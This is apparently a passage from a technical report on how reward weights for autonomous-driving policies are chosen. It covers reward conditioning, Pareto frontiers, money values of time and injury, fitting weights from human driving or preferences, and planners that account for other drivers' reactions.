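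These weights are very lenient by the indifference test. A trip has a final goal and up to three waypoints, so it earns at most about 4 points. With α at 3, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4 points. If the crash happens halfway and ends the trip, the car finishes with −2, so driving and staying parked score the same on average when two in three trips end this way. The trained policy crashes far less often than that. The weights determine how much danger the car would accept in exchange for progress, and in this traffic it could apparently avoid almost all collisions without giving up much of that progress.

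For their longest test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 50 vehicles at a time, all driven by the same policy with the weights in the last column. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. They cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, but the comparison favors the policy, mainly because the test was in simulation and every other driver was the same policy with the same careful weights. The test also left out the random control errors used in training, made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, which added a small safety margin by hand, and had the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three.

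GigaFlow also provides evidence on whether a policy can learn to keep a safe gap from crashes alone. On nuPlan, where a car-following model drives the other vehicles, its policy scored 93.8 out of 100 for time-to-collision, matching the best planners in the comparison. The policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained without a closeness cost scored 62.5. The two policies differ in many ways, and the test conditions may too. But GigaFlow's policy probably benefited from training in which up to 10 percent of vehicles brake sharply at random moments and up to 5 percent sometimes fail to see other vehicles, so following too closely leads to crashes.

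Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested what the weights change by running the policy in recorded scenes with 200 random weightings and looking for the weights that best explained the differences in its paths. The preferred position within the lane explained the most, followed by how close the car must get to its goal. The collision weight was not among the top six. It may matter mostly in dangerous moments, which rarely appear in a comparison of ordinary paths.

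Other papers have adopted the scheme, including *TerraTransfer* (2026). In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) use it to train a policy that then teaches a second policy to drive from camera images. They fix the weights at what they call a "careful-driver" setting, with the collision weight at the top of its range but the speeding penalty at zero. The lack of a speeding penalty is probably harmless because the simulator caps each vehicle's speed.

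### The Tartu reproduction

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, applied GigaFlow's approach to a map of their own city, where they hope to run a real car. Each waypoint earns 0.25 point, and a collision subtracts

C × (1 + 0.1 × speed)

where the software draws C between 0 and 1 for each car. At 10 m/s the penalty is 2 × C:

| C | Points lost | Equivalent in waypoints | Does the collision end the drive? |
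|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | no |

A trip has up to eight waypoints, so at C = 1 a single collision cancels the progress reward for an entire trip. At C = 0.05 the car loses less than half a waypoint's reward and can keep driving, because a collision ends the drive only when C is at least 0.5. Ending the drive is an implicit second penalty, since the car also loses the rest of its trip. GigaFlow has no cars as careless as the one at C = 0.05, because its speed penalty doesn't depend on the collision weight α. Even a car with α = 0 loses a full waypoint's reward in a crash at 10 m/s.

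The policy did respond to its weights. As well as being involved in 49 percent of collisions, cars with C below 0.1 were especially likely to hit each other. Pairs of them made up only 1 percent of all pairs but accounted for 8 percent of collisions. If every pair has the same opportunity to collide, the relative risks follow from these figures:

| Cars in the pair with C below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Risk compared with the first row |
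|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | about 13 |

The second driver's weight made little difference over most of the range, but it seems to matter a lot at the lowest weights. A careless car was roughly three and a half times as likely to collide with another careless car as with a more careful one.

In the CARLA tests, every penalty was set to its training maximum, yet the policy often broke the rules at red lights. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 violations. About 84 percent came from a mismatch in the rules, because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16 percent, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across only the lane that enters the junction, and the car drove around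 the end of it. A heavier penalty would not have stopped this, because conditioning changes only the weight of a term and cannot correct what it measures. GigaFlow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it trained with much the same rule.

The reward also has no term for right of way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one entering from a side road. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. A car trained this way might pull out at the junction in the running example and rely on the other driver to brake, without any penalty.

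The reproduction performed much worse overall than the original. On the longest CARLA benchmark, the better Tartu policy had a driving score of 23, compared with GigaFlow's 92. The Tartu policy's network was about a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's, and it had not trained on CARLA's maps.

### Successor features

A second approach keeps the terms separate for longer. A conventional value network predicts the return, in which the weights have already merged progress, closeness and time. A network with successor features predicts the total of each quantity separately, and the software applies the weights only when the car has to choose an action. In the running example, the predictions at the junction would be:

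| Option | Progress points | Seconds inside the margin | Extra seconds | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Wait for a clear gap | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With λ = 0.3, c = 0.1 and K = 100, going scores 10 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 9.3 and waiting scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the car goes. Raising λ to 0.6 lowers the score for going to 8.7, so the car waits, and neither calculation needs new training.

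This method is limited because each set of predictions assumes the car will keep driving as one of its existing policies would. Given new weights, the software scores every action under every existing policy and picks the action with the highest score. The result can combine behaviors from those policies, but it may miss a way of driving that none of them has learned.

In *Skills to Drive*, Szoke, Aradi and colleagues trained six policies on a simulated three-lane motorway, each with one aim: avoiding crashes and other events that end a run early, keeping to a desired speed, changing lanes, keeping right, following safely, or not cutting in. The reward term for safe following measures how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead relative to its own speed, so it ignores the size of the gap.

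They then ran 100 drives with a weighting that combined all six aims. An existing version of the method crashed in 29 and their improved version in 7. A conventional policy trained on that exact weighting had no crashes, though it twice ended a drive by going too slowly. When they doubled the weights on following and cutting in and dropped the two lane terms, only two of the improved version's drives ended early for any reason. So new weights change the driving immediately, but in this test a policy trained for the chosen weighting was safer than one assembled from parts.

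### The Pareto frontier

Before choosing weights, a designer may want to see which trade-offs are available. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier. On the frontier, the car cannot improve either safety or progress without losing some of the other.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, maps a frontier for a simulated truck on 3 km of motorway. At each step the truck receives three separate reward values, all in euros: a safety score, the driver's wages and the energy cost. The safety score is 4.41 for reaching the target and −1,000 for a collision. As in reward conditioning, one network receives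 the weights as an input, but training concentrates on the weightings where the policy seems to have the most room to improve.

Pathare and colleagues then ran the policy with 500 weightings, five drives each, and kept the undominated results. Four of those from the empty road show the pattern:

| Average speed | Distance covered | Energy cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 341 m | €0.16 | €2.79 |
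| 19.0 m/s | 3,012 m | €1.63 | €2.20 |
| 21.2 m/s | 3,011 m | €1.76 | €1.98 |
| 22.1 m/s | 3,016 m | €2.20 | €1.86 |

Moving from the second row to the third adds 13 cents of energy and saves 22 cents of wages. Moving from the third to the fourth adds 44 cents of energy and saves only 12 cents of wages, so the extra speed costs more than it saves. A designer who trained a policy on only one weighting would not see this. The truck in the first row never arrives, but it is on the frontier because no other policy uses less energy. A parked car would be on any frontier of safety against progress for the same reason.

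This frontier is a poor guide to safety, however. Pathare and colleagues excluded every policy that collided in any of its five drives, because an early crash keeps the other costs low and would distort the comparison. Safety is therefore a pass-or-fail test, and a lenient one, since a policy that crashes on a third of its drives would still pass about 13 percent of the time. A separate rule also blocks unsafe lane changes. The three-part reward omits closeness to other vehicles, whereas two earlier single-number rewards in the thesis behind this work, *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026), both penalize near-collisions.

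### A good policy that no weighting selects

A weighted sum can miss part of the frontier, however many weightings the designer tries. Take three policies for a longer route in the running example, with a time cost of 0.1 point per second and no crashes. Each policy drives the same way on every trip, and all earn the same progress reward, so only the costs matter:

| Policy | Trip time | Seconds inside the margin | Cost at λ = 0.1 | Cost at λ = 0.25 | Cost at λ = 0.5 |
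|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 s | 8 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Middle | 112 s | 5 | 11.7 | 12.45 | 13.7 |
| Cautious | 120 s | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

All three policies are on the frontier because, compared with either of the others, each is faster or stays farther from other vehicles. But the middle policy never has the lowest cost. The bold policy has a lower cost whenever λ is below 0.4, and the cautious one does whenever λ is above 0.16. Together, these ranges cover every possible value of λ.

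This is because a weighted sum depends only on averages. A car that drives boldly on five trips out of eight and cautiously on the other three also averages five seconds inside the margin, but its trips average 107.5 seconds instead of the middle policy's 112. This mixture is better for a fleet operator who cares about totals. A passenger experiences individual trips, though, and may prefer five seconds of closeness on every trip to eight seconds on most of them. A rule limiting each trip to six seconds inside the margin would select the middle policy.

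Pathare and colleagues' method searches only for policies that are best under some weighting, a set they call the convex hull. Reward conditioning has the same restriction because it trains the policy on a weighted sum at every setting.

### Choosing after training

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, show what a designer gains by choosing late. They ran one conditioned policy through 1,000 difficult traffic tasks at three settings. A run scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. They then trained the policy further and repeated the test:

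| Setting | Score before | At-fault collisions before | Score after | At-fault collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| Halfway | 64.2 | 4.03% | 73.6 | 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Before the extra training, switching the policy from normal to aggressive reward weights raised the score by 11 points and the at-fault collision rate by 0.6 percentage points. At the normal setting, 23 percent of runs timed out, often because the car kept yielding, so more aggressive weights helped it finish.

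In the extra training, the software went back to a point before a failure and retried the task with five driving styles. It kept a retry only if the car succeeded without causing a new or earlier crash or road departure for anyone else, and then trained the policy at the normal setting to imitate it. This improved both measures at every setting, so the original policy was not on the frontier. A measured trade-off therefore describes only one trained policy, and better training may remove part of it. The imitation also makes the weights a less reliable guide to how the car drives, because at the normal setting it now sometimes drives in a style it learned under other weights.

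With reward conditioning, designers still have to choose the weights, but they can wait until they see the effects. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights until the policy matches a good recorded driver, and other researchers set them from verbal descriptions. Designers also choose the range of weights before training, and the policy has no experience outside it. For their careful settings, the GigaFlow, Tartu and Rowe teams all put the collision weight at the top of its range, so the upper limit set the crash penalty. In GigaFlow, that penalty is about equal to the reward for one long trip at 10 m/s. In the running example, matching the American crash rate would take a penalty equal to the reward for 860,000 trips, far beyond any weighting these policies trained on.

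## Taking the weights from money values or human choices

A policy that accepts any weighting must still be given one before it can drive on a road. Designers can base the weights on the prices that governments put on time and injury, or on the choices that people make. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The return for a drive would be the change it causes in the expected net profit of everyone it affects. All the terms would share a unit, so the designer could add them without weights. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving work that optimises such a reward.

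### Time and injury in dollars

One proposal is to value outcomes without a market price by what people would pay to gain or avoid them. American agencies already do this for deaths and delays. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million per statistical life in 2025 prices. The Federal Aviation Administration stresses that this figure values reductions in risk, not life as such. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

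Travel time also has an official dollar value, which USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets as a percentage of hourly income that varies with the trip's purpose, mode and distance. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 per person-hour and $13.7 million per death, both in 2024 prices. At these values, one statistical death equals about 628,000 person-hours of delay, or about 72 years of continuous delay for one person.

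The same slides apply these prices to a level crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. Each year, removing the crossing would save time worth $403,155 and reduce risk by an amount worth $9.59 million, so safety accounts for 96 percent of these benefits.

The exchange rate between time and deaths is uncertain. The FAA gives a range of $7.9 million to $18.5 million for testing how much a result depends on the value of a life. At the matching time value of $19.40 an hour, one death equals between 407,000 and 954,000 hours. The rate also depends on the purpose of the trip. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal values of time as $21.80 an hour for personal travel and $37.20 for business. A car that used both values would accept 1.7 times as much risk to save a minute for a business traveller as for someone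 on a personal trip.

To put the running example into money, take one passenger at $19.40 an hour. The time cost of 0.1 point per second then makes one point worth about 5.4 cents. Guidance from USDOT (2024) prices crashes in the same 2023 dollars:

| Outcome | Price | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One second of the passenger's time | $0.0054 | 0.1 |
| Crash with damage only | $9,500 | 176,000 |
| Crash with injuries | $329,500 | 6.1 million |
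| Fatal crash | $14.8 million | 275 million |

At K's starting value of 100 points, a crash costs $5.39. The 8.6 million points that matched the American crash rate come to about $463,000, somewhat more than the cost of the average injury crash. At the junction, a one-in-a-thousand chance of even the mildest crash costs $9.50, while a ten-second wait costs 5 cents, so the car should wait up to 29 minutes to avoid that risk.

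Using money values also changes the progress term, because the 10 points for the trip are worth only 54 cents. If the passenger would pay $5 for the ride, subtracting the cost of 100 seconds of time leaves $4.46. Driving and staying parked then score equally when the car has one damage-only crash every 2,100 km, which is roughly the drunk teenager's crash rate from the audit of published rewards. If every crash caused injuries, they would score equally at one crash every 74,000 km. A reward with officially approved prices can therefore still favour driving for a car that often has minor crashes, because it also counts the value of the ride.

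Discounting can undo the balance that money values set between progress and closeness. USDOT discounts future costs by 7 percent a year, which makes almost no difference within a drive, but the discount factors common in training can halve the value of a dollar within seconds.

### The missing price of a near miss

USDOT's table lists dollar values for deaths, several grades of injury, and crashes in which nobody is hurt. It has no value for a near miss, so the designer can take c and K from it but not λ.

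The closest comparison in the guidance is standing on public transport. USDOT values an hour spent standing at twice an hour of ordinary travel, so the discomfort of standing adds $19.40 an hour. If a second inside the two-second margin were as unpleasant as a second of standing on a train, λ would be 0.1. A λ of 0.5 would put the cost of closeness at $97 an hour, five times as much. That may be reasonable for a frightening near miss, but it seems high for a slightly short gap in slow traffic.

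Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem with late braking. A passenger may be briefly afraid because the driver does not seem to have noticed a hazard, even though the driver has seen it and the car stops safely. Ratings after each ride could quantify that fear, but people report their own experience unreliably and may tire of being asked. Whether passengers use the service again might be better evidence.

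Neither measure covers the driver behind. Knox and colleagues want the reward to reflect the interests of everyone affected, including other road users, nearby residents and the companies involved, but do not specify how much weight each should get. Suppose turning into the gap saves the car's passenger ten seconds but delays five vehicles behind it by three seconds each. The turn gains ten seconds if only the passenger's time counts, but loses five overall if everyone's time counts equally.

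Whether to count costs to people outside the trip may matter less for crashes than one would expect. USDOT cites an estimate that these people bear only 10 percent of the crash costs of light vehicles, so leaving those costs out would lower K by about a tenth. Their share of near-miss costs is probably much larger, since the person who has to brake is often in the other vehicle. Pricing each passenger's time separately would also raise a question of fairness, because time values rise with income and the car would take more risks for richer passengers. USDOT uses national averages, which it says can partly or fully address such concerns.

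### Fitting the weights to human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded driving and looks for the weights under which that driving would score well. A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better-scoring drive:

chance of choosing a drive = e^(return of that drive) / sum of e^(return) over all available drives

Suppose that recordings show many drivers at the junction in the running example, who choose between two seconds inside the margin and a ten-second wait. With c at 0.1 and K at 100, going scores 0.9 − 2 × λ more than waiting. In the recordings, 30 percent of drivers go, so the average driver spends 0.6 seconds inside the margin. The software guesses λ, predicts how drivers with that λ would behave, and corrects the guess:

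new λ = λ + η × (predicted seconds inside the margin − recorded seconds)

With a step size η of 0.5 and a first guess of 0.45, the first rounds go like this:

| Round | λ | Predicted share that goes | Predicted seconds inside the margin | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 35% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 33% | 0.66 | 0.83 |

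The weight settles at 0.87, where 30 percent of the predicted drivers go. The update works like the one that enforced a closeness limit, but with the drivers' average in place of the limit. In a reward with more terms, each weight gets its own update of this kind. For example, the progress weight rises if the recorded drivers cover more distance in a given time than the predicted ones. Predicting whole drives takes a lot of computation, because the software has to plan or train again whenever the weights change.

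The answer also depends on what the designer assumed about K. The recordings here determine only the total 2 × λ + 0.001 × K, which has to be about 1.85. A λ of 0.87 with K at 100 fits them as well as a λ of 0 with K at 1,847. The first would mean that drivers dislike closeness itself, and the second that they only fear a crash. Recordings in which closeness and crash risk vary separately could distinguish the two explanations, but the designer would need good estimates of very small risks.

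Knox and colleagues add that these methods traditionally learn only the weights, so the designer still has to choose the terms. A neural network could learn the whole reward function, but then it is harder to see what the function rewards. In either case there is no obvious way to check the result, since the true goal is what the designer was trying to find. Knox and colleagues suggest running the audit's checks on learned rewards too.

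Even a perfect fit would describe how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. Some drivers take a gap because they misjudge it, and in the fit their mistake counts as a willingness to be close. Passengers may also want a larger margin because they have no control over the car. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that people want a car to match their own driving style, whether aggressive or defensive. In a driving simulator, people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than they thought. A λ fitted to such a person's driving would therefore be too low for them as a passenger. Nobody gets hurt or arrives late in a simulator, though, so the study cannot establish how large λ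 should be on the road.

### Choosing between two drives

People can also judge drives that they would never produce themselves. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, show a person two simulated drives and ask which is better. The software keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates it after each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × min(1, e^(return of chosen drive − return of rejected drive))

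Each answer lowers the probability of the weights that disagree with it, and the drop is larger for weights that favour the rejected drive more strongly. Weights that agree with the answer keep their full probability. One answer never rules out a weight completely, because people make mistakes. After each update, the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Take the two drives from the beginning of this report, one lasting 90 seconds with no closeness and the other 70 seconds with four seconds too close. With c at 0.1, they tie at λ = 0.5. Suppose that the person picks the slower one. A second pair then offers a saving of 28 seconds for the same four seconds of closeness, which ties at λ = 0.7, and this time the person picks the faster drive:

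| λ | Before any answer | After the first answer | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 34% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 34% | 25% |

After two answers, 0.6 is the most likely value of λ, though far from certain. The answer to a question adds almost no information if every plausible λ favours the same drive, so Sadigh and colleagues' software looks for a pair of drives where either answer would remove as much probability as possible.

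This method suits λ better than K. People can watch four seconds of tailgating and judge whether saving 20 seconds would justify it, but they cannot see the difference between crash risks of one in a million and one in ten million. However, they may mind closeness less on a screen than in a moving car. An advantage of the method is that they do not have to take the passenger's view. A designer could show the same turn from the seat of the driver behind, and would probably get a higher λ.

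### The designer's weights as evidence

Most designers instead tune the weights until the simulated car drives well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the resulting weights as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the situations used for tuning. Its method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose weights that produce good driving in those situations, judged by the designer's true standards. It then uses the chosen weights to calculate a probability for each possible set of true weights.

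Suppose a designer tunes the car at the junction with 300 vehicles an hour on the main road. The car should decline the five-second gap, and it does when λ is 0.5. But it would decline that gap at any λ above 0.35, so the designer's choice is little evidence of whether the true value is 0.5 or 5.

The difference appears at 1,800 vehicles an hour, where declining the gap means waiting about 80 seconds longer and loses 8 points. Taking the gap loses 1.1 points if λ is 0.5 and 10.1 if it is 5. A car that applies the written weight literally takes the gap. Inverse reward design accounts for the fact that the tuning never covered this case, and a car that uses it waits if it picks the option with the best worst-case score.

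The worst case depends on which values of λ the designer initially considers possible. If λ can be at most 3, going loses at most 6.1 points and the cautious car goes. If λ has no upper limit, the car won't enter any gap that would bring it inside the margin, and it may never join a busy road. A designer who uses this method in heavy traffic therefore still has to choose an upper limit for λ, though not λ itself. The alternative is to tune the car in heavy traffic too, which would narrow the range directly.

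### Half an hour of human driving

Recorded driving can also influence a policy without being used to set reward weights. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies in self-play with a reward that had only two terms, 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and none for closeness to other vehicles. They first trained a separate network, the anchor, to imitate about 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's recordings. They then froze the anchor and penalised the main policy whenever its action probabilities differed from the anchor's.

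They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, with the other road users replaying their recorded movements:

| Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

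The last column also counts collisions that were not the car's fault. Thirty minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but road exits more than doubled and the overall success rate stayed the same. Ten minutes lowered the success rate, but the remaining collisions were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23 percent without the anchor to 2 percent with it.

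The anchor also slowed the car down, raising the average run time from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. In the videos, the anchored cars followed at greater distances, cut in less and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the faster driving without the anchor to time pressure from discounting. The anchor thus offsets that pressure and partly acts as a closeness penalty, but it doesn't show how many seconds of delay a second of closeness is worth. The designer still has to set the strength of the pull towards the anchor.

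The 30 minutes of driving that the anchor copies come only from the vehicles that made the recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues chose these vehicles because their data are usually the best. Their driving may well be more careful than an ordinary motorist's. Given what Basu and colleagues found, that could be an advantage, but it also means the result may not hold for an anchor built from a random half-hour of traffic.

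*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger model of human driving as the anchor and also rewards each action according to how likely it is under that model. With this guidance, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not reduce performance. Human drivers usually have a destination, so a policy that imitates them makes progress even without a reward for it.

### Weights set in plain language

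Passengers could also say what they want. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to set the weights of a motion planner. The model receives a description of the traffic scene and a request such as "I'm feeling dizzy." It gives each of six cost terms a whole number from 1 to 10 and sets a target speed. The software divides each number by the average of the six and multiplies the result by a default weight that an expert tuned by hand. The passenger reads a plain-language description of the change and confirms it before the new weights take effect.

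Dividing by the average can move the weights in unexpected ways. For the dizzy passenger, the model raised the numbers for smooth driving and left collision risk at 5, which gives a collision weight of 86, below the default of 100. For a passenger who was very late, it lowered the smoothness numbers and again set collision risk to 5, which gives a weight of 115. But the ratio to the other terms is what matters, and the collision weight fell from 45 to 25 times the weight on keeping up speed.

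These requests made little difference to progress in a merge through moving traffic, because the surrounding vehicles determined when there was room. The dizzy passenger's car took 10.2 seconds and the late passenger's took 10.0.

In a second test, the car was on a ramp and had to let an uncooperative vehicle pass before merging. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the language model two descriptions. The first put safety ahead of progress, and with the resulting weights the car gave way safely but was slow to regain speed after merging. The second stated that the car was already in the lane, with a clear path and no immediate risk of a collision. With the weights from this description, the car accelerated during the merge and hit the other vehicle.

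Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say the description led the model to give collision risk too little priority. But by their formula, the collision weight was at its default and the speed weight was 40 percent above its default. The late passenger's weights favoured speed even more, and that car merged without a crash. The planner's fixed, very large penalty for any path with a collision risk above 5 percent also failed to prevent the crash. The mistake was to use the weights before the car had finished merging, when they would have been reasonable only afterwards.

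Switching from the cautious weights to the fast ones after the merge produced a safe and quick manoeuvre. A person, or a program that classifies traffic scenes, has to decide when to switch. If that decision relies on a false description of the scene, a better language model would not fix the error on its own, and a passenger who approves "drive faster" has no way of noticing it.

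## How other drivers' reactions change the balance

The junction calculations assumed that the other vehicle would not react to the car. A real driver on the main road may brake when a car starts to pull out, or speed up to close the gap. A planner has to predict which before it can estimate how long the car will spend inside the two-second margin, and that prediction can matter as much as λ.

### When every path looks blocked

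Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what they call the freezing robot problem, which arises when a robot has to cross a dense crowd. The robot's planner predicts where each person will walk, without accounting for how they might react to the robot, and looks for a path that stays clear of everyone. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planner finds no safe path, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people can walk through the same crowd without much trouble.

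Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even with perfect predictions of where everyone will walk, the robot has to fit between fixed paths, and each extra person takes up more of the same floor. The best path gets worse as people are added, until there is no way through. Uncertainty adds to the problem because the further ahead a planner predicts, the more ground each person might cover, until the predicted areas merge and block the robot.

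The same thing can happen at the junction. Suppose vehicles pass two seconds apart without a break, and the planner predicts that each will hold its speed. It then predicts that a car pulling out from rest will be hit. Setting λ to zero does not help, because the predicted collisions still rule out every turn. Lowering K, the collision penalty, would get the car moving, but only by making a predicted crash acceptable. A high λ alone can also keep the car waiting, but in that case the car could turn without a collision, and it waits because the penalty for closeness outweighs the value of the trip.

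People get through crowds because others make room for them. One way to put this into a planner is to predict that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot takes. Trautman rejects this, because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd and would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The alternative is to treat the robot as one more walker and predict everybody's paths together. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to the product of the individual predictions, multiplied for every pair of walkers at every moment by

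1 − α × e^(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety distance and α sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, two walkers in the same spot multiply the probability by 0.01, two at distance h by 0.40, and two at three times that distance by 0.99. The software finds the most likely set of paths, the robot takes the next step of its own path, and the calculation starts again with new observations. If somebody does not make room, the observations soon outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them.

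This factor works much like a closeness penalty, except that the planner expects both parties to do some of the avoiding. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested it over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At close to one person per square metre, their most developed version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version. In one run Trautman describes, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

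An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people moved. The robot also wore a sun hat, because diners had barely noticed an earlier, slimmer version. A driver who fails to brake at 15 m/s may also cause a serious crash, not just the bump a pedestrian gets from misjudging a slow robot.

### When the planner expects others to brake

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, went further in using other people's reactions. Their planner models the human driver as also maximising a reward, which they estimated from human driving. For each action the car might take, the planner works out the driver's best response and scores the two together. As a result, the car merges in front of a person to make them slow down, or backs up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. The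 optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

In the later *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go. It also learns from the other driver's response, since attentive and distracted drivers react differently. The planner was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

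A two-car version of the running example shows how much the car's choice depends on its prediction of the other driver's reaction. The car can turn in front of one approaching vehicle, or wait ten seconds and lose 1 point. K is 100 and λ is 0.5. If the other driver holds their speed, the chance of a collision is one in a thousand and the car spends two seconds inside the margin, as before. If the other driver brakes, suppose the gap reopens after half a second and there is no collision.

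| Prediction | Expected collision cost | Closeness cost | Total cost of going | Cost of waiting | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver holds their speed | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | waits |
| The driver brakes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | goes |

The car waits at any λ above 0.45 with the first prediction and goes at any λ below 2 with the second. Between those two values, the prediction alone determines whether the car is timid or pushy.

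A planner could also assign a probability to each reaction. At these weights, the car goes if it estimates the chance of braking at above about 12 percent, which is a weak safeguard. With K at 8.6 million, the value that matched the American crash rate, it goes only if it estimates that fewer than about one driver in 11,500 would fail to brake. A large K therefore restrains the car only if the planner allows for drivers who don't react. If it assumes that drivers always brake in time, the expected collision penalty is zero, and no value of K changes the decision.

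The closeness penalty can even reward the car for making the other driver brake hard. Suppose gentle braking reopens the gap in 1.5 seconds and hard braking reopens it in 0.5. At λ = 0.5, hard braking reduces the penalty by half a point. Raising λ to 1, the obvious way to make the car less pushy, doubles that reduction. When λ is above 2, the car waits unless it can get the other driver to slow down before it pulls out. If it can do that by edging over the line, the gap may never fall below two seconds. The penalty is then zero at any λ, even though the other driver had to brake for a car that should have given way.

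Whether this is a fault depends on the road. In traffic that never leaves a gap, edging forward may be the only way to join, and human drivers often do it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this work, describes the aim as influencing people towards safer outcomes. But a reward that covers only the car's own progress and its closeness to other vehicles doesn't distinguish a driver who willingly let it in from one who had to brake hard.

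### Counting the other driver's reward

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed the same shift. Planners that kept out of everyone's way were too conservative, and planners that took account of people's reactions began to cut them off. Their remedy is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ_c × max(0, the driver's cost − the driver's cost in an alternative)

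The weight λ_c sets how much the other driver counts. The alternative is what would have happened if the car had behaved differently, for example by staying at the line. Sun and colleagues subtract the driver's cost in that alternative because the car would otherwise be penalized for delays it did not cause, such as a queue further ahead, and might become too cautious. The car gets no reward for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative.

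Suppose the driver at the junction loses three seconds by braking and spends half a second inside the margin. Under the weights the car applies to itself, that is a penalty of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 point. With λ_c at 1, the total penalty for going is 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80, less than the 1.00 for waiting, so the car still goes. That seems defensible when going saves the car ten seconds and delays someone else by three. If a second driver behind also loses three seconds, the total rises to 1.10 and the car waits. With only one driver affected, the car waits only if λ_c is above 1.36.

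In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a selfish car turned left at once and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed. In a lane change, a higher courtesy weight λ_c made the car leave a larger gap in front of the human driver, and when traffic was slightly faster, the car merged behind the driver instead.

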